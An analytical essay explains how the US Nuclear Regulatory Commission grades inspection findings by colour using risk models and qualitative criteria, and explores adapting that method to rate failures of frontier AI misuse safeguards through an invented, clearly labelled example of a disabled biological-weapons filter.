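# Rating the significance of AI oversight findings without a mature risk model

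## How the US nuclear regulator rates an inspection finding

A significance rating is the grade a regulator or auditor gives a safety shortcoming to show how much it matters and how much attention it deserves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's commercial power reactors, has graded its inspection findings by colour since 2000. Green is the least serious, followed by white, yellow and red. For findings about reactor safety, the colour is based on how much the shortcoming raised the estimated frequency of an accident that damages the reactor core, a number the NRC gets from a risk model of the plant. Nobody has a validated model of that kind for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, so anyone who grades a shortcoming at an AI developer needs a substitute. The requirements for that substitute depend on what the model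 does for the NRC.

Inspectors follow the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (SDP, 2026), chapter 0609 of the agency's Inspection Manual. The NRC issued the current edition on 30 April 2026 in a package of 25 documents, listed as *Inspection Manual Change Notice ADVANCE SDP* (2026), and it took effect on 18 May. "ADVANCE" refers to the ADVANCE Act of 2024, in which Congress told the agency to look for ways to improve its inspections.

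### A plant risk model in miniature

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model for estimating how often a plant should expect a bad outcome. The analyst first identifies the events that can upset the plant, called initiating events, and estimates how many times a year each one happens. For each event, the analyst works out which safety systems must then operate to keep the core cool and how likely each system is to fail when needed. An event tree shows these possibilities as paths that branch according to whether each system works or fails.

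In a simplified example with invented numbers, a reactor loses its main feedwater once in ten years. This is the water that normally carries heat away through the steam generators. A backup set of two feedwater pumps should then start, but one time in a thousand it fails to deliver water. The operators then have one more option, known as "feed and bleed", in which they pump water straight into the reactor's coolant system and let hot coolant out through valves. They fail at this one time in a hundred. A real event tree would have more branches.

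| Main feedwater lost (per year) | Backup pumps | Feed and bleed | Result | Frequency (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | work (0.999) | not needed | core safe | 0.0999 |
| 0.1 | fail (0.001) | works (0.99) | core safe | 0.000099 |
| 0.1 | fail (0.001) | fails (0.01) | core damage | 0.000001 |

Each frequency is the product of the numbers along its row. The bottom row gives 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million (10⁻⁶) per year. A full PRA has many such trees, and the plant's core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the frequencies of all paths that end in core damage.

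The 0.01 in this multiplication has to be the chance that feed and bleed fails *given that the pumps have already failed*, which can be much higher than the chance that it fails on an ordinary day. Suppose one pump failure in ten comes from a loss of electrical power that also disables feed and bleed. The conditional chance rises from 0.01 to about 0.11, and the accident becomes eleven times as frequent, although both systems look just as reliable as before when an engineer tests them separately. Risk analysts call this a common-cause failure, and much of the work in a PRA is finding such links.

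The NRC has a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model for every reactor site. It runs these models in a program named SAPHIRE, according to *The Significance Determination Process for Findings At-Power* (2020), the appendix for reactors in operation. An April 2026 edition has since replaced that text. The models represent what equipment can do in an accident, which may be more than its official purpose. For example, a core spray system might be designed to cope with large pipe breaks, but the model can credit it in any accident where the core needs water and the pressure is low enough for the system to work. The general test is whether equipment could keep working for 24 hours.

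The large early release frequency (LERF) is a companion measure to CDF. It covers the worse accidents in which a lot of radioactive material also escapes the containment building early. Inspectors use it mainly for findings about containment.

### From a bad procedure to a colour

Suppose an inspector at this plant finds that one of the two backup pumps has been unable to start for 60 days because the company's maintenance procedure left out a step.

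The inspector must first establish a performance deficiency. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that a deficiency exists when the licensee, the company that holds the operating licence, failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. If a pump fails because of a poor procedure, the deficiency is the procedure, and the NRC calls the failed pump a degraded condition. In *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026), the NRC tells inspectors to explain how the deficiency led to the condition and to describe the condition without adding hypothetical failures. Inspectors can make a reasonable judgement about the link without a rigorous root-cause study.

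The next step is the more-than-minor test. If a deficiency is minor, the NRC does not count it as a finding and gives it no colour. Until this year inspectors made that decision under a separate chapter, but the 2026 revision moved it into the SDP. One of the new criteria that Morgan Lewis describes covers safety systems that stayed functional despite a deficiency. If the system needed no help to stay functional, the deficiency is minor. If it stayed functional only because of repairs, compensatory measures, a revised procedure or a new analysis, the licensee gets a green finding. The pump did not stay functional, so this criterion does not apply to it.

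The inspector next checks whether the finding screens to green. They first decide which of seven areas of safety, called cornerstones, the condition affects, then answer the yes-or-no questions in the corresponding appendix. For a pump like this one, the questions in the 2020 edition of the at-power appendix were about how long equipment had been out of action. The limit for one train (one of the redundant halves of the system) was the outage time the licence allows. It was 24 hours if two separate systems were out, and three days for certain risk-significant equipment outside the licence's technical specifications. If the answers to all the relevant questions were no, the finding was rated green and the process ended. The NRC acknowledged that the licence's outage limits did not necessarily come from risk calculations, but argued from operating experience that equipment out for less than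 its limit is generally not risk-significant. These limits are commonly a few days, so a 60-day outage fails the screen and the finding goes on to a detailed risk evaluation.

An Inspection Finding Review Board normally meets at this point so that managers can agree on what the deficiency is and how to evaluate it. A senior reactor analyst does the calculation. In its *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021), the NRC says that experienced senior inspectors need 18 to 24 months of training for that job, and it warns against giving the software to others as a "black box".

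The analyst alters the model to match the plant as it was. With one pump gone, suppose that the other fails three times in a hundred, so that the chance of losing the backup system goes from 0.001 to 0.03. Core damage by this path now has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, thirty times the normal figure. But the plant ran in that state for only 60 days of the year. The increase in CDF, written ΔCDF, is therefore:

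ΔCDF = (3 × 10⁻⁵ − 1 × 10⁻⁶) × 60/365 ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ per year

The NRC arrives at the same quantity by a weighted average. It takes the CDF of the degraded plant for the fraction of the year that the fault lasted and the baseline CDF for the rest, and then subtracts the baseline. (The 2021 text prints the fault's fraction of the year in both terms, which looks like a slip. A weighted average needs the remaining 305 days in the second term, and with that correction the answer is again 4.8 × 10⁻⁶.)

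The 60 days are the exposure time, which the NRC defines as the period, including time under repair, when the equipment could not perform the function the PRA assigns to it. The NRC notes that this can differ from the period when the equipment was inoperable under the licence. Since 2008, the maximum exposure time has been one year.

The colour then follows from the bands in the 2026 chapter:

| Colour | ΔCDF per year | ΔLERF per year | Significance | The NRC's description |
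|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 10⁻⁶ | up to 10⁻⁷ | very low | "cornerstone objectives are fully met with nominal risk and deviation" |
| White | above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | above 10⁻⁷, up to 10⁻⁶ | low | acceptable performance, "but outside the nominal risk range" |
| Yellow | above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | moderate | still acceptable, "but with significant reduction in safety margin" |
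| Red | above 10⁻⁴ | above 10⁻⁵ | high | "may be associated with an unacceptable loss of safety margin" |

Each band is ten times as wide as the one below it, and each LERF threshold is a tenth of the matching CDF threshold. The NRC's 2011 and 2026 editions use the same thresholds, but the 2011 edition calls yellow "substantial" and the 2026 edition calls it "moderate". A finding of 3 × 10⁻⁵ would be yellow in either edition, so readers can tell from the number that the milder word doesn't mean a milder problem. They couldn't check this on a scale made only of words.

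The pump finding is white, with a ΔCDF of 4.8 × 10⁻⁶. This rating depends heavily on exposure time. With the same fault, the finding would stay green for the first 12 days, turn white on the 13th and yellow on the 126th. It could never reach red, because a full year gives only 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. The other inputs matter just as much. If the operators failed at feed and bleed three times in a hundred instead of once, ΔCDF would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, and the same 60-day outage would be rated yellow.

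For that reason, another qualified analyst must review any evaluation that comes out above green, checking among other things whether the main assumptions are reasonable and whether the treatment matches similar past cases. The result then goes to a panel of managers, which follows the rules in the NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026). The panel has four voting members: the manager who sponsors the finding, usually from the regional office, and one member each from the division that runs the oversight programme, the relevant technical division at headquarters, and the Office of Enforcement. They must reach a consensus, meaning that every member at least generally accepts the outcome. If they have not reached one after a second meeting, the question goes to more senior managers.

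The panel's colour is final if it is green and preliminary otherwise. If the staff lack the information to make reasonable assumptions, and the uncertainty could move the colour across several thresholds, the panel can announce the finding as "greater than green" and tell the licensee what information would narrow it down. The licensee may reply to a preliminary colour or a "greater than green" finding, in writing or at a public conference, before the NRC issues the final colour. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the issue. A licensee that still disagrees can appeal.

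The NRC uses the colour and a set of performance indicators in its Action Matrix, which determines how closely it oversees the plant. A finding above green can bring supplemental inspections. The licensee must correct green findings too, but they do not by themselves bring that extra scrutiny.

### Why the condition gets the rating

The SDP rates the added risk that the licensee's deficiency created while it lasted, regardless of the outcome. Main feedwater stayed on throughout those 60 days and no one needed the backup pumps, so a rating based on outcomes would have been zero even though the plant was one pump short. Core damage is so rare that almost every deficiency ends harmlessly, so rating by outcome would make most safety findings worthless as warnings.

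This also partly keeps luck out of the licensee's grade. If main feedwater had failed on day 40 through nobody's fault, the finding would still be the 60-day pump outage, and it would still be white, because the NRC treats a random initiating event as part of the plant's baseline risk, which is its risk without any licensee deficiency. That baseline already allows for occasional random failures and for the usual amount of equipment out of service for testing and maintenance.

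NRC staff use a separate procedure for events, estimating how risky an event was to decide how large an inspection to conduct. The estimate covers everything that was out of order at the time, whoever caused it. The NRC says the estimate may give useful insights but was never meant to grade findings. If an event reveals a deficiency, the deficiency goes through the SDP like any other.

A deficiency that causes the event is harder to rate. Say that a botched repair cuts off main feedwater. Because the event has already happened, its usual frequency of one in ten years no longer applies, so the NRC has the analyst set that initiating event to 1.0, set all other initiating events to zero and calculate the chance of core damage. With both backup systems healthy, the miniature model gives 1.0 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵. Subtracting the baseline of 10⁻⁶ leaves 9 × 10⁻⁶, a white finding just short of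 yellow. If the repair had also knocked out one backup pump, the result would be about 3 × 10⁻⁴, a red finding. The core survived in both versions. Here the actual event sets the starting point for the calculation, but the colour still depends on how much protection remained between that event and core damage.

The NRC does not assign a colour to a rule violation as such either. If the faulty procedure had covered a pump that plays no part in any accident sequence, the violation would be the same but would add no risk. A licensee can also break a rule without a performance deficiency, for instance when it could not have foreseen the cause, and the NRC then deals with the violation outside the SDP. Conversely, a licensee can have a performance deficiency without a violation if it falls short of a standard that is not a legal requirement. The NRC states that none of this excuses licensees from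 compliance.

Measuring from the baseline also separates the effect of a licensee's deficiencies from the risk that any running reactor carries. Equipment sometimes breaks even when a licensee does everything right. In the NRC's view, a failure it cannot trace to a deficiency should not count against the licensee, but should prompt a look at whether the rules are good enough.

This method can understate how exposed a plant was when several faults overlapped. The NRC gives the example of three simultaneous faults, one from a deficiency, one from a random failure and one from a planned test, which together might be very significant. The SDP rates only the deficiency, with the other two faults at their normal values. When two independent deficiencies overlap, each gets its own colour, and they are combined only afterwards, in the Action Matrix. A colour is therefore a fair measure of what one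 deficiency contributed, which seems to me a defensible basis for judging a company's performance. Someone who wanted to know how close the plant came to an accident would need the other assessment.

### What the number does for objectivity

The NRC wants its ratings to be objective, meaning that different people who apply the same decision logic to the same conditions and assumptions get the same result. The model almost guarantees this. Anyone who accepts the inputs for the pump (0.1, 0.001, 0.03, 0.01 and 60 days) will get 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is white in the table of bands. A licensee that thinks white is too harsh has to argue that a particular input is wrong, and can't just say that the finding was not very serious.

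The model does not guarantee that its inputs are right. The NRC says its staff don't need to prove their assumptions and often have to rely on engineering judgement. It argues that the bands are wide enough to absorb some disagreement. That helps a finding in the middle of a band more than one near the edge, and the pump finding is only a factor of two below the yellow band.

The agency also insists that the process is "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based", a term it reserves for decisions that rest solely on the numerical result. The NRC concedes that its approach might count as risk-based by this definition, but considers it risk-informed because inspectors, technical staff and the managers on the panel are supposed to understand and challenge the most influential assumptions, and because the panel also weighs qualitative factors that could raise or lower the risk. This position is reasonable,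 but it makes the objectivity of the final colour depend partly on the quality of an argument among a few people. Outsiders can follow only some of that argument, because the NRC has restricted public access to the site-specific models since the attacks of September 2001.

Even so, the people involved are arguing about the same quantities in the same units. The NRC lacks that common basis for some findings. It keeps no PRA models of spent fuel pools, for example, and its 2020 appendix sent findings that challenged a pool's design limits to a separate procedure based on qualitative criteria. In such cases, raters have to agree on what the inputs are before anyone can check whether the same inputs lead to the same colour.

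## What a rating of an AI safeguard failure would have to measure

As of the end of 2026, one public authority can issue findings about frontier developers and three other arrangements are due to produce more, but none of the four has a published scale for grading findings by severity. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules under it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway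 and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 3 December 2026).

Illinois lawmakers have gone furthest in specifying what an auditor must report. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and to describe any "material deviations". A missing section in a public document and a disabled weapons filter might both count as material deviations, and the auditor has no duty to rank them. The accord's auditors are to assess whether internal controls work, but there is no formal mechanism for enforcing the result, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's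 AI Strategy* (2026). The Commission is at an earlier stage. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a tool used before formal proceedings.

The NRC's ΔCDF suggests what a severity scale for these bodies could measure. The analyst would replace core damage with some serious harm that an AI model could help to cause, and the broken pump with a failed safeguard:

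added risk = exposure time × (harm frequency with the safeguard degraded − harm frequency with it working)

Exposure time is a fraction of a year here, and both frequencies are per year.

### An invented finding

The NRC tells staff who develop a new rating procedure to test it, preferably on real findings, though it allows hypothetical ones. No set of graded findings exists for frontier AI, so the following case and all its numbers are invented.

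A developer sells access to its model by several routes, such as its own app, a programming interface and a cloud company's platform. Each route has three safeguards against people seeking help with a biological weapon. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, a separate program called the misuse filter blocks requests and answers that contain dangerous biology, and staff monitor accounts and close suspicious ones. During a software update, engineers accidentally switch off the filter on one route, which carries 5% of the developer's traffic. Nobody notices for 30 days because the release procedure has no step for checking the filter. In the NRC's terms, the deficiency is the missing check and the degraded condition is the switched-off filter.

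| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon, all routes together | 10 a year |
| Chance that refusals fail to stop an attempt | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that account monitoring fails to stop it | 1 in 5 |
| Chance that the filter, when on, fails to stop it | 1 in 20 |
| Chance that an attempt leads to mass harm once it is past all the layers | 1 in 1,000 |
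| Time the filter was off | 30 days |
| Share of ordinary traffic on the affected route | 5% |

With the filter working everywhere, the frequency of mass harm is 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Where the filter is off, the factor of 0.05 becomes 1. If every attempt went through without a filter, the frequency would therefore be 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, an increase of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. (Multiplying like this assumes that the layers fail independently, which is doubtful, since a wording that gets past the model's refusals may get past the filter too.)

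The simplest assumption is that attempts follow ordinary traffic, so that 5% of them arrive by the unfiltered route:

added risk = 30/365 × 0.05 × 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷ per year

That falls in the NRC's green band, just under the limit of 10⁻⁶. The NRC set its bands for core damage, and no regulator has set any for mass harm from AI, so the colours here only show how far apart two answers are.

### When attackers look for the gap

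In the pump example, the chance of losing main feedwater was the same whether or not the backup pump worked. People who want a weapon can respond to a missing safeguard. Someone who gets blocked in the app can try the cloud platform an hour later, and can tell others what worked. If all ten attempts a year move to the open route for as long as it stays open, the factor of 0.05 disappears:

added risk = 30/365 × 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year

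That result is yellow, and it is twenty times as large as before even though the filter, the 30 days and all three failure rates are the same. The finding goes from green to white when about 6.4% of attempts use the open route, which is only slightly more than that route's share of traffic, and to yellow at about 64%.

Attackers might also need time to find the gap. If attempts follow traffic for the first 20 days and all move to the open route for the last 10, the added risk is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is white. So the inspector needs to know when outsiders could have discovered the gap, as well as when it opened and closed. An open route could also attract people who would otherwise not have tried. If attempts rose to a little over six times their usual rate and all used the open route, the finding would be red. That rate amounts to only about five attempts in the 30 days.

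A developer that stores its traffic may be able to find evidence of where attempts went by running the repaired filter over the 30 days of requests from the affected route. The expected number of serious attempts there is about 0.8 if everyone moved there and 0.04 if attempts followed traffic. If attempts arrive at random, the developer is about 14 times as likely to find at least one if everyone moved. Finding none is much weaker evidence that attempts followed traffic, because there would be a 44% chance of an empty log even if everyone had moved. An empty log also wouldn't prove that the finding was green, because a rating like the NRC's is for the condition, not the outcome.

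### What frontier AI lacks

Most rows of that table have no real values. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system fails, while a frontier AI system has general-purpose abilities and works in open-ended settings. The paper finds no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is, even though the EU's Code of Practice tells the developers who sign it to use state-of-the-art methods. Scenario-based risk models attempt to estimate some of the missing numbers, but some of what is missing is a matter of definition, which better estimates would not supply.

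#### An endpoint

Core damage is an engineering condition that means much the same at every plant. The closest equivalent in AI law is the definition of "catastrophic risk". The Illinois act sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or that does over $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded control. California uses the same measure. For New York, Levi and colleagues report a threshold of 100 people, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amended definition as the same as California's. Even an agreed definition of this kind would count a billion-dollar hack and an epidemic that kills millions equally, as one event each.

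It might be better to stop the calculation earlier, as the NRC does when it counts damaged cores rather than deaths. The AI equivalent could be a serious attacker getting past every safeguard. In the example, that happens 0.01 times per year with the filter on and 0.2 times with it off. If all attackers moved, the 30 days added about 0.016. This approach leaves out the 1 in 1,000, the number with the least evidence behind it. But someone would have to set new colour bands, and the rating would no longer reflect how much the model's help was worth to the attacker, which could be almost nothing for a weak model.

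#### A baseline

Nobody has a figure for the normal risk of a frontier model with all its safeguards working, and the choice of baseline can produce odd ratings. If the filter had always missed half of all attempts instead of one in twenty, losing it would add less risk. In the case where all attackers move, the added risk would fall from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to about 8 × 10⁻⁶, and the finding would drop from yellow to white. The developer with the worse filter would get the milder rating, even though its ordinary risk with the filter working would be ten times higher.

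The same arithmetic applies to reactors, but the NRC also relies on licensees' continued compliance with its technical requirements to maintain safety margins, so a plant can't get milder findings by running with inadequate pumps. An AI regulator would either need a minimum standard for safeguards as well as a rating for lapses, or have to measure lapses against the performance the developer claimed for the filter.

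A rating would also have to account for what attackers could have got elsewhere. Under the Illinois act, a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". An auditor who followed that definition would discount information available in a library, but not information the same person could have got from a rival's unfiltered model.

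#### A unit

The NRC counts core damage per reactor per year, while an AI finding could be counted per model, per developer or per product. Jackson and colleagues chose to study AI systems, including the tools and interfaces around a model, reasoning that most risk modelling would assess the whole system. The example supports that choice, because the same model was safer on the developer's other routes.

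A finding's colour can depend on whether the analyst rates each model or the developer as a whole. If the open route served three models and the attackers split evenly among them, rating each model would give three white findings of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, while rating the developer would give a single yellow one. Both units already have some basis in law, since in Illinois the audit covers the developer and transparency reports accompany each new model. Using an annual rate also causes problems. Thirty days without a filter is a twelfth of a year, but it is half the time the public had access to a model that the developer withdrew after two months. An annual rate also assumes that the number of attempts is fairly steady, which seems unlikely when each new model can do more than the one before.

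#### Failure rates against people who adapt

Rating a filter's failure requires the chance that the filter stops a person, but testing it on a fixed list of dangerous requests measures the chance that it stops a single message. An engineer can estimate how often a pump fails to start by counting failures over many starts under similar conditions. A determined attacker, however, will reword a blocked request and send it again. If 1 in 20 test requests gets through and each rewording had the same independent chance, 14 tries would give the attacker better than even odds. Real rewordings are not independent, and repeated tries give the staff who monitor accounts more to notice, so the attacker's actual chance could be well above or below that.

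Few good methods exist for closing that gap. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, especially for frontier systems, whose abilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software around them. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

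#### An end to the exposure

The NRC counts a failure as lasting until the equipment can do its job again. That works fairly well for the filter. A person who got dangerous instructions on day 12 still has them after the repair, but the 1 in 1,000 can include whatever that person does later, so the 30 days only need to cover the period when people could get help.

Multiplying the added risk by the length of the lapse fails for stolen weights, because the risk continues after the developer fixes the lapse. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on other computers without filters or account monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing. Suppose thieves copy the weights during a 30-day security lapse, and the theft leads to one extra serious attempt a year with no safeguards to stop it. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding,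 the theft adds 10⁻³ per year. Counting only the 30 days gives 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is yellow. Counting a full year, the NRC's maximum, gives 10⁻³, ten times the threshold for red, but the copy still exists after that. An analyst could instead add up all the harm that the theft made possible, whenever it happens, but would then need to guess how long the stolen model will remain useful to an attacker.

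Under one of the headings in the Illinois act's definition, unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident if death or bodily injury results. A developer whose weights were stolen last week would not have to report the theft under that heading if there were no known victims.

### Why use it without the numbers

While Illinois lawmakers were debating the audit requirement, a representative of the industry group TechNet complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). That is a fair complaint about an audit whose only test is "substantially complied". The added-risk formula gives the auditor a list of things to find out, though it would still require judgement.

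| Part of the calculation | What an inspector would collect in the example |
|---|---|
| Exposure time | Configuration records showing when the filter went off and came back on |
| Where attempts went | Traffic on the route, how easily a stranger could sign up, and whether blocked users reappeared there |
| Number of attempts | Requests the repaired filter flags in stored traffic, and blocked requests on other routes |
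| The other layers | Whether refusals and account monitoring worked on that route during those 30 days |
| The filter when on | Results of tests by people who were trying to beat it |

The developer holds most of these facts, and some will be lost because companies delete logs. An inspector who starts with the formula knows on the first day to ask the developer to preserve the route's traffic. On paper, the law gives inspectors the access they need. The Illinois auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. According to Mondaq, the Commission can demand documentation from model providers under Article 91 of the AI Act and, if that is not enough, evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Staffing may be a greater constraint than legal access. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*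 (Stan, 2026).

The formula also shows which facts are most worth checking, even when the numbers are rough. Whether attackers moved to the open route changes the answer by a factor of up to 20. Whether the filter normally misses 1 attempt in 20 or 1 in 50 changes it by about 3%, because the filter's normal protection, which was lost, was nearly complete in both cases. An auditor with a week to spare should spend it on sign-up records rather than more filter tests.

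Some comparisons need even less information. Suppose account monitoring had been off instead of the filter, on the same route for the same 30 days. With the invented failure rates, losing the filter adds 4.75 times as much risk as losing monitoring would. The number of attempts and the chance that a success leads to mass harm are the same in both cases, so they cancel out. The share of attempts on the route also cancels out if attackers would have changed routes to the same extent in both cases. An auditor could therefore rank two findings of the same kind at one developer without knowing the number of attempts or the chance of mass harm, which are the hardest to estimate, but could not rank a biological finding against a cyber one this way.

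An obvious objection is that the formula makes guesses look like a measurement. "1.6 × 10⁻⁵" looks like an NRC result, and a reader who sees it in an audit report will assume that comparable work went into it. The errors in the guesses also compound. In the case where all attackers moved, if each of four inputs (the number of attempts, the failure rates of refusals and monitoring, and the chance of mass harm) is probably right to within a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product is probably right only to within a factor of about nine. That gives a range from 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, or from white to red. Even a factor of three is optimistic for a number like the 1 in 1,000, which nobody can observe.

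Guesswork in the inputs is a good reason not to print a single figure, or a colour derived from one. It is a much weaker reason not to do the calculation, because an auditor who writes a word instead is still guessing. An auditor who rates the finding "low" because the route carried only 5% of traffic has assumed that weapon-seekers use that route as often as ordinary customers do. The calculation shows that assumption as a factor of 0.05, so the developer and the public can dispute it directly instead of arguing over the word "low".

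The NRC expects its staff to use the best available information, defined as what is "accessible, applicable, and ready for use" at the time of the review, and it can announce a finding as "greater than green" before settling on a colour. An AI auditor could similarly report the inputs, who supplied each one, and the range from white to red. Someone would still have to decide whether the final rating should follow the middle of that range or its pessimistic end, which is a policy choice the formula can't settle. Until then, the strongest rating an auditor could defend for the example is "probably above green if attackers could find the gap", reported with the sign-up records and traffic logs that bear on whether they could.

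## How the NRC rates findings its risk models cannot handle

Some reactor findings could receive nearly as wide a range of colours as the switched-off filter. Suppose a plant's flood wall had a hole in it for a year, and water coming through would almost certainly lead to core damage. Experts estimate that a flood of that height happens between once in 10,000 years and once in a million years. The added risk is roughly the frequency of the flood, between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ per year, so the finding could be yellow, white or green. A better model of the plant wouldn't narrow that range. For such cases the NRC has its *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria*, known as Appendix M. Staff describe seven attributes of the finding, and a panel of managers chooses a colour. The October 2024 edition made only editorial changes to a 2019 revision.

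### Who may use Appendix M

Other SDP appendices send some findings straight to Appendix M. Before using Appendix M in any other case, staff must conclude that no other appendix suits the finding, for example because they have no tool for that kind of finding or because it involves physical processes that nobody can yet model well. A planning panel, an early meeting of the Significance and Enforcement Review Panel, must then confirm that conclusion.

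When another appendix gives a colour that seems too high or too low, NRC staff may not switch to Appendix M to change it. They must keep the colour and, if they think it would lead to the wrong response, ask for a deviation from the Action Matrix. This prevents managers from choosing a method for its result. An AI auditor would be more tempted to do so, because the auditor has no default method and can make the filter finding green or yellow by changing one assumption about attackers. The auditor would have to commit to a method before seeing any results.

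### From a first estimate to a colour

The analyst begins with an initial evaluation to rule out colours. It can be a quick calculation or a purely qualitative argument, and it uses reasonably conservative assumptions, such as giving operators little or no credit for restoring failed equipment. If the finding comes out green even under these assumptions, the process ends. Otherwise the analyst writes down the most influential assumptions, how different ones would change the result, and what information is missing. For the flood wall, this step rules out only red.

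The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* also cautions that, in a complex system, assumptions that look pessimistic may not give the worst result. It adds that the analyst may have biased the inputs on purpose, so the panel should allow for that bias if it uses the result as a starting point.

Staff then describe the seven attributes:

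- **Defence in depth:** whether enough independent layers of protection remained.
- **Safety margin:** how much spare capacity was left beyond what the plant's codes and safety analysis require.
- **Extent of condition:** whether the problem was isolated or could affect other equipment.
- **Degree of degradation:** how badly the equipment or programme was impaired.
- **Exposure time:** how long the problem went uncorrected.
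- **Recovery actions:** whether the plant had established ways to restore the lost function or limit the harm.
- **Additional qualitative attributes:** anything else with a clear link to the safety significance of the finding.

Defence in depth is the attribute with the most guidance. The NRC lists seven considerations for it, including protection against common-cause failures and against human error. It prefers engineered systems to procedures and human effort, so a plant that relied heavily on extra patrols to make up for a broken system would look worse. For the seventh attribute, staff should ask whether other decision makers would likely raise the same point.

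The staff who worked on the finding then weigh and combine these insights. The NRC refers them to an example in another of its instructions but sets no weights. If the result is above green, they fill in a form with a row for the basis of each attribute and a line at the bottom for the colour. The form shows which facts the panel considered but has no place to record how much each one counted.

### The formula the NRC dropped

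Appendix M grew out of complaints about the SDP's first years. In June 2002 an NRC panel responded to a formal dissent by agency staff, and in August the agency's Inspector General published an audit. The executive director set up a task group, which reported that December. According to the NRC, the common recommendations were to deal with uncertainty, clarify the guidance and make decisions on time. Managers already had to review findings that the SDP couldn't evaluate, but they had no separate procedure for those reviews until the NRC issued Appendix M in December 2006.

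Speed was one of the main aims. In a 2018 draft, marked up to show its changes, the NRC set a goal of 90 days and told staff not to develop new models, run experiments or seek in-depth expert elicitation.

Use of the appendix later rose for a time, partly because of external-flooding findings. Critics inside and outside the agency wanted clearer conditions for using it and a framework for reaching a decision from the attributes. The Commission asked staff whether they needed to make the use of qualitative factors more predictable. The staff responded with a formal scoring method, set out in the NRC's 2016 draft *Technical Basis for Non-Quantitative Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making*.

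The draft had ten attributes, each with a list of criteria. Staff would give each relevant attribute low, medium or high importance, and could raise that level if the finding affected several of its criteria. All attributes had equal weight, to avoid subjective judgements about which mattered more. One or two attributes of low importance would not change the preliminary colour. Two of medium importance could raise it, and one of high importance should raise it. The colour could never go above the upper limit from the initial evaluation.

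The pump finding is a useful test of this method because the risk model has already rated it white, at 4.8 × 10⁻⁶. If the initial evaluation cautiously assumes that operators fail at feed and bleed one time in ten instead of one in a hundred, the added risk becomes 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ and the upper limit is yellow. The pump had completely lost its function, which the draft rated as high importance, so the finding stays yellow and the formula returns the cautious estimate unchanged. The same would happen with any finding in which equipment completely lost its function.

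Equal weights didn't remove the need for judgement either, because somebody had to choose the criteria. A breach of the plant's technical specifications could count under both defence in depth and regulatory compliance. Defence in depth had seven criteria and could gain importance as a finding affected more of them, but exposure time had only one. A fault that lasted less than about six months did not count under exposure time.

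The NRC eventually abandoned the formula and issued a narrower update in January 2019. The NRC cites feedback from staff and outsiders, other changes that had made the SDP more efficient, and a decline in the use of Appendix M. It doesn't describe the feedback, so it's unclear whether the objections included the faults in the pump test. The decline in use would have been a reason to stop even if the formula had worked, since few findings would have needed it.

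### Fixed rules where core damage is not the measure

For several kinds of finding, the NRC uses decision trees and thresholds that its staff worked out in advance, rather than a risk model or open-ended judgement.

#### Emergencies and radiation

Emergency planning protects the public after the reactor's other defences have failed. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) therefore sets the probability of an accident at 1.0. Inspectors ask whether the company could still have done what the plan requires, such as warning local authorities. They rate a lost function more severely than a degraded one, and they put most weight on six of the sixteen planning standards. The rating is the same even if the reactor was shut down when the inspector found the fault.

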